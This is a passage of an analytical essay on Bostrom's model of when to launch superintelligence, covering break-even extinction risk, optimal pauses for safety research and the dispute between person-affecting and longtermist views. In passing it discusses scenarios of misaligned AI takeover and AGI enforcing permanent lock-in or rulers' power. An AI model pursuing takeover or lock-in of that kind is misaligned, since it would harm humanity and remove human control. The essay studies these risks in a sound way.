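This holds for any risk below 97 percent. This break-even risk is so high because a successful launch multiplies people's remaining years by 35. If success raised their remaining years only from 40 to 60, the break-even risk would be 33 percent.

The general formula uses the mortality hazard, which is the chance of dying per year, given survival so far. Call it *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. With a constant hazard, life expectancy is one divided by the hazard. If *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after, then never launching gives *q*₀/*m*₀ quality-adjusted years and a successful launch gives *q*₁/*m*₁. Launching is better if

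*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

If life after the launch is twice as good, the break-even risk rises only from 97.1 to 98.6 percent in the 1,400-year case, but from 33 to 67 percent if success adds 20 years.

These figures are for the risk of extinction. Bostrom adds that people might accept an even higher chance of launching a misaligned superintelligence, perhaps as high as 100 percent, because a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. But this holds only if the survivors live much longer than they otherwise would. If a takeover killed half of humanity, the other half would each need over 80 more years of life to make up for the loss.

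A failed launch could also lead to outcomes worse than death. One commenter on Bostrom's paper thought AI might leave many people in inescapable servitude, particularly if it obeyed a few powerful people. If failure were as bad as success would be good, the break-even risk would fall from 97 percent to about 49 percent.

Another reader noticed a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The model then treats a 97 percent chance of killing everyone the same as a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people and let the rest live 1,400 years. The reader expected nearly everyone to find the second option horrific, and argued that the first is worse for anyone who cares at all about humanity's survival. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy goes up, not which risks are acceptable, and that setting out to kill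 people may differ morally from letting technology advance.

### How long to wait for a safer launch

The choice is more realistic if people can wait while researchers make the system safer. Suppose that the risk *p* falls at a rate *k*, so that with *k* = 0.1 it drops by roughly a tenth each year. Waiting a little longer has three effects on a person's life expectancy, given here per year of waiting:

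1. The risk of a failed launch falls by *kp*, and each unit of that reduction is worth 1/*m*₁ years, the life expectancy after success.
2. The person lives through the wait, which adds one year.
3. The person may die before the launch, with probability *m*₀, and so lose a chance of 1 − *p* of living another 1/*m*₁ years.

Waiting stops paying when the gains equal the loss:

*kp*/*m*₁ + 1 = *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁

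Multiplying by *m*₁ and solving for *p* gives the risk at which to launch:

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*k* + *m*₀)

For example, if *k* = 0.1, *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400, the threshold is 0.0243/0.125, or about 19 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, it falls to that level after ln(0.5/0.194)/0.1, or about 9.5, years. The formula matches the one in the appendix to Bostrom's paper. His table gives 9.4 years because he assumes the risk falls by exactly a tenth each year, which makes *k* slightly larger than 0.1.

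Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour launching early. With a starting risk of 50 percent, Bostrom finds that progress of 50 percent a year justifies waiting 3.9 years, because researchers soon finish most of the work. Progress of 1 percent a year justifies no wait, because deaths during the wait would outweigh the gain in safety. The longest waits come when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but still fast enough to justify waiting.

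For someone who takes the impersonal view and wants humanity to survive, individual deaths during the wait would still be bad, but the main drawback of waiting would be the chance that something else destroyed humanity first. If that background risk of extinction is *h* a year, humanity has the best chance of surviving both the wait and the launch if it launches when *p* falls to *h*/(*k* + *h*). With *h* at 0.1 percent and *k* still 0.1, the threshold is about 1 percent, and a risk that starts at 50 percent takes about 39 years to reach it. On these figures, someone who counts only existing people would launch 30 years earlier, at nearly 20 times the risk.

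A 2021 forum post compared these two thresholds using almost the same rates. According to the post, publishing better safety techniques could sometimes increase the danger by lowering the risk just enough for a selfish developer or a threatened government to launch when humanity as a whole should still wait.

People who care about the whole future can also have reasons to favour speed. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that faster technological development may make a catastrophe less likely overall, even if it raises the risk for a while. Humanity would spend less time at each dangerous level of technology, and people would become rich enough to give up income for safety sooner. But the argument is about speeding up technology in general, and the paper makes exceptions for extreme policy failures and for cases where the acceleration itself adds to the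 danger. Building superintelligence before researchers know how to control it could easily be one of those cases.

### A death rate that is too high

The model's waiting times are too short, even for someone who counts only existing people, because it overstates how many of them would die in the near term. A constant hazard of 1/40 per year gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it implies that almost 200 million of the world's 8 billion people would die in the first year. The actual number is about 62 million, or 0.8 percent of the population, based on the daily death toll Bostrom cites. Most people die late in life, so a population can have an average of 40 years left and still lose few of its members in the next ten.

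Replacing the 2.5 percent death rate with the actual rate doesn't affect the choice between launching now and never launching, which depends on the average number of years people have left. But it greatly changes the timing, because the harm from waiting is the number of people who die before the launch. In the illustration, the launch threshold falls from 19 percent to between 6 and 7 percent, and the wait grows from 9.5 years to about 20. The best wait is somewhat shorter than that, because today's population will die at a faster rate as it ages. For a starting risk of 20 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, Bostrom finds a wait of eight months, but the corrected answer is roughly ten years.

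A person-affecting view still favours launching earlier, and at a higher risk, than the impersonal view. But these corrected waits would be long enough for a serious programme of safety research, and they are much longer than the delays recommended in most of the paper's tables.

### What discounting and the value of extra years change

At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the 1,400 years after a successful launch count as only about 33, and the 40 years without a launch count as 18. The break-even risk for launching immediately then falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the break-even risk rises to 72 percent.

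Each further year may also be worth less to someone who expects a very long life. Bostrom points out that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. To represent this, he raises the quantity of discounted, quality-adjusted life to the power 0.74, a typical value from studies in health economics. Doubling a life then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of success is at least 60 percent.

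The next table shows Bostrom's optimal waiting time as he adds these changes one after another. He uses the constant hazard of 1/40 throughout.

| Version of the model | Risk 20%, progress 10% a year | Risk 50%, progress 10% a year | Risk 50%, progress 1% a year | Risk 80%, progress 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | no wait | 14.3 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
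| And life twice as good after launch | no wait | 6.7 years | no wait | 27.1 years |
| And extra years worth less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

Bostrom concludes that the changes move the answer in predictable directions without overturning the basic result. That conclusion is fair when safety improves by 10 percent a year. When it improves by 1 percent a year, discounting alone can turn an immediate launch into a wait of 29 years. Nobody has measured the rate of safety progress, and it may matter more than anything else in the table. Slow progress can also make a very dangerous launch optimal in the model. In the table's last row, the optimal wait is 4.4 years, and the launch still has a 48 percent chance of killing everyone.

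Even if life after the launch were a thousand times as good as life now, there could still be a case for waiting. People would care about almost nothing except their chance of reaching that life, so they would wait as long as safety work raised that chance faster than deaths and discounting reduced the benefit. With safety progress of 10 percent a year and 3 percent discounting, no improvement in the quality of life can justify an immediate launch at a risk above about 34 percent. But a large improvement does make discounting favor an earlier launch instead of a later one, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

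### Why the paper favours a short pause at the end

So far the model has treated safety progress as steady. Bostrom thinks researchers will learn fastest just after developers have built a system capable of full AGI and before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then study the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their own work. He divides the time after that point into four stages:

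| Stage once the system exists | Length | Fall in risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Very rapid progress | 0.3 years | 70% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| Very slow progress | no limit | 2% |

The first stage removes about 30 percent of the risk in under four months, and the first two together remove nearly half. If the system already exists and the risk is 20 percent, Bostrom calculates that the best pause is 1.3 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 10 percent. If the risk is 80 percent, the best pause is 6.3 years.

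Many of the pauses in Bostrom's tables last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which he assumed progress would slow down. The model therefore supports pausing while researchers are still learning quickly, but it provides no independent evidence that they will stop learning quickly after 1.3 years. If the hardest problems took five years of rapid work on the finished system, the same reasoning would lead to a pause of about five years.

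Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and the first half of that advice can add a lot of risk. Suppose that AGI is ten years away, the risk starts at 50 percent, and safety improves by 10 percent a year until the system exists. If developers can't be hurried, the best policy in Bostrom's model is to pause for one year at the end of the ten, then launch at a risk of about 10 percent. If they can be hurried, the best policy is to get AGI immediately, pause for 4.1 years, and launch at a risk of about 19 percent. When the model counts only existing people and uses the inflated death rate, its best policy therefore nearly doubles the chance of extinction to bring the launch forward by about seven years, a trade that hardly anyone with an impersonal view would accept.

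Tests could make the pause more useful. In a further version of the model, the developers do not know how dangerous their system is, and they run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test 30 percent of the time, so developers learn little from a single pass, but a series of failures clearly indicates danger. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a date in advance. Bostrom notes that this works only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

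A long pause would also carry risks, because systems just short of AGI could help people make biological weapons or set off a major war while nobody had a superintelligence to defend against them. Bostrom lists many ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. A pause that came too early would look pointless and make people less willing to pause later. One that exempted national security would move the work into the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, progress could be explosive once it ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent.

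Bostrom is most comfortable with a pause by a single developer that is ahead of its rivals and uses up its lead taking extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But in early 2026 the leading developers were only a few months apart, so it might not last through even the two stages of fast progress. A government moratorium or an international agreement could last longer, but with a greater risk of lasting too long. Bostrom sees a possible role for a limited agreement between the United States and China to stop large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

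In the simple model, counting only existing people does not delay the launch forever, though one reader wondered whether each year's population could recommend waiting another few years. The launch threshold depends only on death rates and the speed of safety progress, so people in 2030 would choose to launch at the same level of risk that people in 2026 had chosen. Bostrom describes a more realistic way for the delay to become endless. If the decision-makers are always fairly young and healthy, they may always prefer to wait, and others will have replaced them by the time they are old.

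### Conflicts between old and young

The best launch time for an individual can differ greatly from the average. In the illustration with *k* = 0.1 and a starting risk of 50 percent, someone with ten years left to live should want to launch almost immediately, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait 13 years. Even 13 years is too short, because the constant hazard overstates young people's death rate. The British safety researcher who worked out his own risk in 2022, at age 23, had only a 5.3 percent chance of dying of ordinary causes within 30 years. After 20 years of waiting, the AI risk would be about 7 percent, and one more year would lower it by about 0.65 percentage points. That is more than three times his average yearly chance of dying from something else, so he should still prefer to wait.

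Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off shortens the best wait before launch. Old and sick people may not live to see a later launch, and people whose lives are miserable have less to lose if a launch fails. People in poor countries are younger on average, but not by enough to make up for their shorter lives.

Anyone who thinks that about seventy years is a full life and that further years add little would reach the opposite conclusion. On that view, the young have the most to lose from a failed launch and the old have little to gain from a successful one. Bostrom rejects this view because he suspects that people see little value in extra years of old age only because those years now bring illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.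 People who value their last months that highly would presumably value youth and health even more, though the study doesn't show that they would risk everyone else's life to get them.

Old people may also prefer to wait for the sake of their grandchildren. Bostrom answers that young people may want an earlier launch for the sake of their parents and grandparents, so the two effects roughly cancel out. That may be right for relatives who are already alive, but concern for grandchildren who have not been born yet is not offset in this way, because nobody wants an earlier launch for the sake of relatives who have already died.

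### Longer lives without superintelligence

The case for speed is weaker if medicine can extend lives without superintelligence. If ordinary medical progress doubled the average remaining life from 40 years to 80, the illustration's launch threshold would fall from 19 percent to about 10 percent, and the wait would grow from 9.5 years to between 15 and 16. Bostrom accepts this, writing that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence.

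Bostrom also models a sudden fall in mortality when AGI becomes available. With a starting risk of 50 percent and AGI available now, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 years at a discount rate of 3 percent, and to 14.9 years at 1.5 percent. One reader complained that Bostrom never estimated how likely such a breakthrough was, even though he tried eight scenarios for safety progress. The omission matters because in most of the paper's tables he assumes that only superintelligence will lengthen anyone's life.

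Other readers suggested freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later. If that worked, people who died during the wait might not lose their chance of a long life. Bostrom replied that progress in cryonics or, better still, in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile. He thought there was a decent chance that existing techniques preserve people well enough, but almost nobody uses them. People would accept longevity treatments more readily, though progress on them has been slow. AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress, which gives him another reason to want any pause to come late.

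Participants in a forum thread argued about the same question in 2025. One of them compared the roughly $200 billion a year that the AI industry was spending on research with the less than $10 billion going to longevity research, and proposed spending the $200 billion on longevity instead, with almost no risk of extinction. Someone replied that humanity is not very good at turning money into medical progress on demand. This doubt about how quickly the money would work is reasonable, but even partial success would mean that fewer people die while superintelligence is delayed.

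Bostrom said that if people could somehow become safe individually and collectively, a person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious pace. Someone who counts only present lives therefore has good reason to fund research on ageing as well as AI safety.

The prospect of very long lives also makes safety research more valuable to people alive today. If a successful launch would give people another 1,400 years, lowering the risk of failure by one percentage point adds 14 years to each person's life expectancy, compared with 0.4 years if they would otherwise have 40 years left. This strengthens the case for paying for safety out of ordinary consumption, as Jones proposed. It does little to settle the comparison with malaria nets, because a child who survives malaria might also live to see a successful launch.

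### People who want humanity to survive

Most of the disagreement was about the choice of moral view. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected that a count of quality-adjusted life years leaves out things ordinary people want, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and perhaps a world they can understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. He answered that people also care about their parents, that the wish for the world not to end belonged in the separate analysis he had set aside, and that AI might make the world easier to understand by explaining it.

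Even a fairly weak wish for the world not to end can change the result a great deal. Another reader rebuilt Bostrom's simplest model and asked how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch fell from about 19 percent to about 6 percent. At the death rate people actually face, they would lose almost none of their life expectancy by waiting 11 years.

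Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected more strongly. He thought using this standpoint to guide society was like asking how a sociopath who didn't mind killing other people should avoid dying. He pointed out that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to risk everything on very slim chances of immortality, which would probably have led to extinction long ago. Habryka also complained that the paper often leaves out the condition its conclusions depend on. For example, it describes surgery as the appropriate analogy without adding that this holds only if future people don't count.

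The comparison with a sociopath is unfair, since the model gives equal weight to everyone alive and so cannot justify killing others to save oneself. The point about earlier generations is better. A medieval king whose alchemist promised him eternal life would have had the same incentive to gamble, although his chance of success was close to zero, so the model would not justify the gamble. It would justify one with reasonable odds, and if every generation took such gambles, the species would not last long.

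Habryka had himself described the force of the person-affecting argument in the 2025 thread, writing that someone who didn't care about future people should make immortality for the current generation their key priority, and that building AGI was probably the best way to get it. If AGI took more than 50 years, most people now alive would die first, so on that view even a risk of nearly 50 percent might be worth taking to get it sooner. He did not hold this view, and he guessed that the current rush would be unwise even for people who did. Someone else in the thread thought a delay of about ten years would make sense even for them, if people used the time to work with AI systems they could still control.

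Bostrom replied to Habryka that governments already act mostly for their present citizens, spending much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for people now living, and leaving large debts to the next generation. A commenter who supported Bostrom cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most direct way. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none. He expected almost any politician to be horrified by the prospect of everyone becoming infertile, even if people now alive would be happy until they died.

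Both of them may be right about the public. Longtermist policies are hard to pass because people give little weight to future generations. But even a modest weight on future generations would rule out the earliest launch dates in the paper, as the calculation with a 10 percent sacrifice shows.

### Consent and the use of the result

Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper loosely in favour of acceleration, and that its defenders would fall back on the narrow calculation when challenged. Bostrom said this was plausible. He added that he had no comparative advantage in staying "on message", and that trying harder to do so might remove whatever value his work had.

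Bostrom states in the paper that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy, but some of his wording is bolder. In the version on his website, he writes that once both risks and benefits are counted, it "becomes clear" that life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. The LessWrong version has "becomes plausible" instead, which better fits a result that depends so heavily on the death rate, the discount rate and the speed of safety progress.

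The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, called the paper's restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". He argued that an author is responsible for choosing which analysis to publish now and which to postpone to a future that may never come. He counted Bostrom among the thinkers who had most influenced his views on AI, and was shocked to see him mostly favour speed. At 58, Haggstrom had more to gain from an early cure for ageing than most people, but he feared that AI would kill him before he turned 65.

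Haggstrom also doubted that the model describes what people want. He imagined asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He expected most people to reject even 1 percent and to think the question was mad. Because the gamble could kill everyone, he considered it unacceptably paternalistic to argue that people are confused about their own interests and would accept the gamble if they thought it through.

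Haggstrom's main complaint was that the paper does not discuss consent. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but a handful of developers could launch superintelligence on behalf of eight billion people. He granted that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, and suggested seeking it from a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom had told Kulveit that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a decision whoever makes it, and that the actual process would probably not be the most legitimate one. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it leaves open whether a developer who found the odds favourable would have any right to act on them. Many of the people who would share the risk are young enough to do better by waiting.

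## Extinction compared with disasters that humanity survives, and with a poor long-term future

Bostrom's simplest model has only two outcomes, a successful launch or a failure that kills everyone. Most disasters would leave survivors, and people who agree that extinction would be terrible can still disagree about how much worse it is than a disaster that kills almost everyone.

### Parfit's comparison

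Derek Parfit ended his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a comparison that people still use to introduce the subject, for example in *Evidence, Uncertainty, and Existential Risk*, a podcast interview with the philosopher David Thorstad. It has three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and extinction. He expected most people to say that the greater difference is between peace and the war. He thought the difference between the war and extinction was very much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old.

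If only people now alive count, most people are right that the first 99 percent of deaths are a greater loss than the last 1 percent. The 99 percent war would kill 7.92 billion of today's 8 billion people, and extinction would kill only 80 million more. But extinction also prevents all future people from existing. For someone who gives them even a little weight, killing the last 1 percent is the greater loss, as long as the whole future is worth about as much as the people now alive.

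That assumes the survivors would rebuild, a condition that Barnes made explicit when he used the comparison to object to the phrase "global catastrophic risk". Suppose they have a chance *r* of rebuilding, and the future is worth *F* times as much as the present population. The 99 percent war then loses 0.99 + (1 − *r*)*F*, and killing the survivors too loses a further 0.01 + *rF*. The further loss is larger only if

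(2*r* − 1)*F* > 0.98

Parfit's answer is that the difference between a war that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the 99 percent war. Someone who gives the survivors no better than an even chance of rebuilding should reject this answer however much they value the future, because the 99 percent war would already have destroyed at least half of the future's expected value.

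### A plague that kills half of humanity

Funders have to choose between reductions in risk. Suppose a pandemic programme would lower the chance of a plague that kills half of humanity by one percentage point, and an extinction programme that costs the same would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The pandemic programme would save 40 million expected lives (1 percent of 4 billion), and the extinction programme would save 8 million (0.1 percent of 8 billion). If only people alive today count, the pandemic programme is five times as good.

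If future people also count, the extinction programme is worth 8 million × (1 + *F*). That exceeds 40 million when *F* is more than four, assuming humanity recovers fully from the plague. Four times the present population is 32 billion people, about as many as will be born in the next 250 years at the current rate of roughly 130 million births a year. So the ranking reverses for anyone who gives full weight to roughly the next ten generations, even if humanity never settles other galaxies.

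The ranking may not reverse if the plague could also cause permanent harm. If the plague has a chance *q* of ruining the long-term future as completely as extinction would, the extinction programme comes first only when *F* is greater than 4/(1 − 10*q*). The last column of the table gives the value of the pandemic programme when the future counts for 100 present populations. At that value of the future, the extinction programme would be worth 808 million lives.

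| Chance that the plague ruins the future | Present populations the future must be worth for extinction to come first | Value of the pandemic programme, in lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 40 million |
| 2% | 5 | 200 million |
| 5% | 8 | 440 million |
| 10% | Never comes first | 840 million |

The pandemic programme prevents ten times as many disasters, so it does at least as much for the long-term future if each disaster has a tenth or more of the long-term effect of extinction. In that case, a longtermist and someone who counts only present lives should both choose the pandemic programme.

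### Whether the survivors would recover

In the replies to Barnes, a commenter called titotal argued that disasters short of extinction could be many orders of magnitude more likely than extinction. Titotal found it easy to imagine a virus that kills half the world, but thought that a virus lethal enough to kill everyone would probably die out before it reached people in bunkers, remote villages and Antarctica. Another commenter, Pablo, replied that the comparison should be with existential catastrophe rather than extinction, and that a virus that spared only people in extremely remote places might well destroy humanity's potential.

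Titotal did not see why, because the survivors would still be able to read and could start again. Titotal added that the disaster might even make them safer, by ending climate change and making it less likely that anyone would build AGI. Pablo replied that a few thousand people would face different dangers from ours, and would have to survive all of them until civilisation recovered. Arepo, who thought the simpler pitch had been misleading, argued that recovery is not enough for a longtermist unless the new civilisation eventually spreads beyond the Earth. He also argued that effective altruists were far too confident that it would.

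Pablo's argument is convincing if only a few thousand people survive, but much less so for the plague in the example, which would leave 4 billion people alive, as many as in the mid-1970s. If half of humanity died, the permanent damage would be more likely to come from what the survivors did to each other. For example, in the comments on his *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), MacAskill thought a nuclear war would do great long-term harm even without extinction, because it would destroy many of the leading democracies and leave a less democratic world. He also thought today's world was unusually democratic, so a second attempt might turn out worse.

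Nobody has a good estimate of *q*, but it does not have to be large for a longtermist to take lesser disasters seriously, because they are much more likely than extinction. A commenter on *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* expected far more deaths from events that kill between 10 and 99 percent of people than from events that kill more than 99 percent.

### Choices on which the two views disagree

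A shelter shows most clearly how counting future people changes priorities. Suppose it costs $100 million and holds 1,000 people. There is a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone outside, and the people inside have a 50 percent chance of surviving it and rebuilding. The shelter saves five present lives in expectation, while the same money spent on malaria nets, at $5,500 per life saved, would save about 18,000. If humanity's future is valued at 100 times the present population, the shelter is worth 4 billion lives in expectation. Ordinary pandemic defence, such as better vaccines and cleaner indoor air, helps with outbreaks of every size, so it does far better than the shelter if only present lives count.

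Unlike the shelter, some preparations for recovery could keep billions of people now living from starving. One commenter on MacAskill's post wanted countries to be ready to feed people during a nuclear winter and to run vehicles on wood gas if industry collapsed. The commenter thought these plans would also help the long-term future, because countries that know they can feed everyone by cooperating are less likely to ban trade and fight over food. MacAskill had asked to see this argument spelled out, and it depends on governments believing the plans would work. But someone who counts only present lives could pay for the plans without accepting this argument, particularly given Lifland's estimate that preventing nuclear war already saves lives more cheaply than bed nets do.

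The two views also lead to different priorities in AI. Suppose that terrorists using AI to design a virus would kill 400 million people, and that an AI takeover would kill half of humanity on average, as Greenblatt guessed. A funder can lower either the chance of the attack by one percentage point or the chance of a takeover by 0.05 percentage points. The first option saves 4 million present lives in expectation, and the second saves 2 million. But if the future counts for as much as 100 present populations, and a takeover would lose all of it even if nobody died, the second option is worth about 400 million lives.

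In practice, a lot of work reduces both dangers. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy, argued this in Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), which collected comments during a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that extinction is very hard to bring about, and that much of the everyday policy work on catastrophic risk addresses many kinds of threat at once.

A third disagreement is about how long safety has to last. Assuming ordinary lifespans, nearly everyone now alive will be dead by 2110, so a policy that kept AI under control until then would give them almost all the protection they need. Longtermists also need the risk to stay low afterwards. One commenter on MacAskill's post took 0.2 percent a year as a typical estimate of existential risk. If that rate never fell, civilisation would last another 500 years on average, and raising the chance of surviving this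 century by one percentage point would add only about five years to its expected length. Halving the yearly risk from 2110 onwards would raise the average time remaining at that date from 500 years to 1,000. If there is an 80 percent chance of reaching 2110, this adds 400 years to civilisation's expected length, but almost no one now alive would benefit.

Surviving this century is worth much more if it leads to lasting safety. MacAskill quoted Carl Shulman, who expects the risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Shulman's reasons include cheap ways to detect and block new diseases, space colonies that could survive a disaster on Earth, and aligned AI that could enforce bans on dangerous weapons indefinitely. If civilisation has an even chance of reaching such a state and would then last a billion years, the extra percentage point of survival probability adds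 about five million expected years.

Very long lives would give people alive today a reason to want lasting safety too. In Bostrom's model, a successful launch gives people another 1,400 years on average. A 0.2 percent yearly risk of extinction would reduce that to about 370 years.

### Losses that would not show up as deaths

A future without extinction could still go badly in ways that people alive today would hardly notice, for example through value lock-in. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion, MacAskill said that lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. He thought that AGI could enforce a set of institutions indefinitely, perhaps under rulers it had made immortal, or that groups might settle other star systems and defend them so easily that nobody could ever dislodge the settlers.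 Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, guessed that extinction was at least as likely as lock-in, though he had not thought about it much.

Some kinds of lock-in would affect people alive today. If a small group used AI to seize power in 2030, most people now alive could spend the rest of their lives under its rule. People alive today would have less reason to object to a lock-in that harmed only others. For instance, a law that permanently denied rights to conscious AI systems might benefit everyone who voted for it.

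Those systems could be extremely numerous. MacAskill expects digital beings to outnumber wild animals by more than a billion to one even within the solar system, because the sun gives off about 2 billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. If people treated them as they now treat farm animals, the suffering could far exceed all the suffering in history. Several voters in Tremlett's thread thought that the future would probably be bad on balance, in which case preventing extinction would only ensure that this bad future happened. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on advanced AI, asked one of them, John Salter, why he did not try to make extinction more likely. Salter answered that this would be hard to do without breaking many good rules, such as not killing people.

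Someone can reject the idea that it is good to create happy people and still prioritize future lives over present ones. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, sees no value in ensuring, for their own sake, that future beings exist. For him, preventing extinction mainly benefits the billions of people who would otherwise be killed. But if humanity survives, an astronomical number of beings will exist whose lives could go well or badly, so he would put improving those lives first, whereas a strict person-affecting view gives those later beings no weight.

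The last kind of loss is the easiest to miss, because it could look like success. MacAskill illustrates this with Cockaigne, a mythical medieval land of endless food where nobody grew old. A medieval peasant might think today's rich countries were close to Cockaigne, yet they are far from perfect. Similarly, a future that looked like utopia to us could achieve only a small fraction of what was possible.

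### MacAskill's argument for better futures

*Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, argues that improving the future deserves about as much priority as securing it. MacAskill, who works at Forethought, wrote the essays, some with colleagues. In the first, *Introducing Better Futures*, he treats the expected value of the future as the product of two numbers, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, whether from extinction or a takeover by AI whose goals are worthless. Flourishing is how good the future will be on average if that loss does not occur, as a percentage of the best future that people could realistically achieve.

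MacAskill's example puts Surviving at 80 percent and Flourishing at 10 percent, which is close to his own view. The future is then worth 8 percent of the best one. Removing every risk to survival would raise that to 10 percent, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as guaranteeing survival.

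The next table applies the same calculation to other values. The first three rows use numbers from the essays, and the last two test the argument.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from guaranteeing survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
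| 10% | 10% | 9 points | 9 points | 1 |
| 80% | 90% | 18 points | 8 points | 0.4 |

Flourishing is the larger problem whenever its percentage is lower than the one for Surviving. MacAskill says that the argument fails for people who think doom is very likely, but someone who shared his 10 percent estimate for Flourishing would have to put the chance of survival below 10 percent to reverse the ranking. The ranking depends more on the Flourishing estimate. If the typical surviving future achieved 90 percent of what was possible, survival would be the larger problem even at MacAskill's own odds of survival.

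That depends largely on whether value keeps growing in proportion to resources. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill described a "Common-sense Eutopia", in which a very large population lives extremely well, without war, until the sun dies in about five billion years, but never leaves the solar system. About 10^22 stars are within reach. If value is proportional to resources, this future has less than 1/10^22 of the value of the best one. It would then be better to accept near-certain extinction in return for a one in 10^22 chance of an ideal society around every star. MacAskill found that conclusion wild, and more troubling than any other problem for classical utilitarianism. He thinks the rival views have serious problems too, and he is not happy with any view he has considered. Anyone who thinks there is a limit to how good a future can be has much less reason to accept a figure as low as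 10 percent.

In *Supplement*, a fuller version of the case, MacAskill (2026) also compares how neglected and how tractable the two problems are. He roughly estimates that Flourishing is about 100 times larger in scale, 10 to 100 times more neglected, and 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. Combined, these estimates favour work on Flourishing by a factor of 10 to 1,000. He concludes only that it is at least roughly as high a priority, which suggests that he puts little trust in the combined figure. He is least sure of his estimate for tractability.

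MacAskill's argument about neglect starts from the present-generation argument. Most people badly want to stay alive. By the method Shulman and Thornley used, Americans should be willing to pay more than $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that kills them all. MacAskill does not expect them to pay that much, but he expects spending to rise as the danger becomes more obvious. Hardly anyone cares as much about whether distant galaxies are put to good use. So if campaigners convince the public that AI threatens everyone alive, a longtermist's money may do more good elsewhere.

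This depends on people acting on their wish to survive. MacAskill wrote that existential risk can be high only if there is a major failure of rationality. Commenters replied that such failures are normal, and that people spend more on their local sports teams than on research into ageing, which will kill most of them. One added that AI companies are in a race, so a developer that stops does not remove the danger if a more optimistic rival carries on. The risk could therefore be high even if everyone wants to survive.

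### Which worlds need saving

MacAskill has a further reason to discount work on survival. If you prevent a catastrophe, you were probably in a world that was heading for one, and such a world may be badly run in other ways. In his illustration, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and Flourishing of 19 percent, while the badly run one has a 38 percent risk and Flourishing of 1 percent. Average Flourishing is 10 percent. But 95 percent of preventable catastrophes are in the badly run world, so the average future saved has Flourishing of only 1.9 percent. Preventing catastrophes is therefore about a fifth as valuable as it first appears.

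The effect depends on a correlation between danger and bad government, which one commenter on MacAskill's post doubted. Competition between companies and countries makes AI more dangerous, but it has also produced much of human progress. A world under a single all-powerful government might be safer but have a worse future. MacAskill said he was torn, and that competition had worked well for reasons that might not hold after AGI, such as the large gains still available from science and economic growth. Another commenter thought a world that achieved *lasting* safety would probably have learned to cooperate, which would make its future better than average. Neither side has much evidence, so the factor of five is better read as an illustration than as an estimate.

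### Whether anyone can improve the distant future

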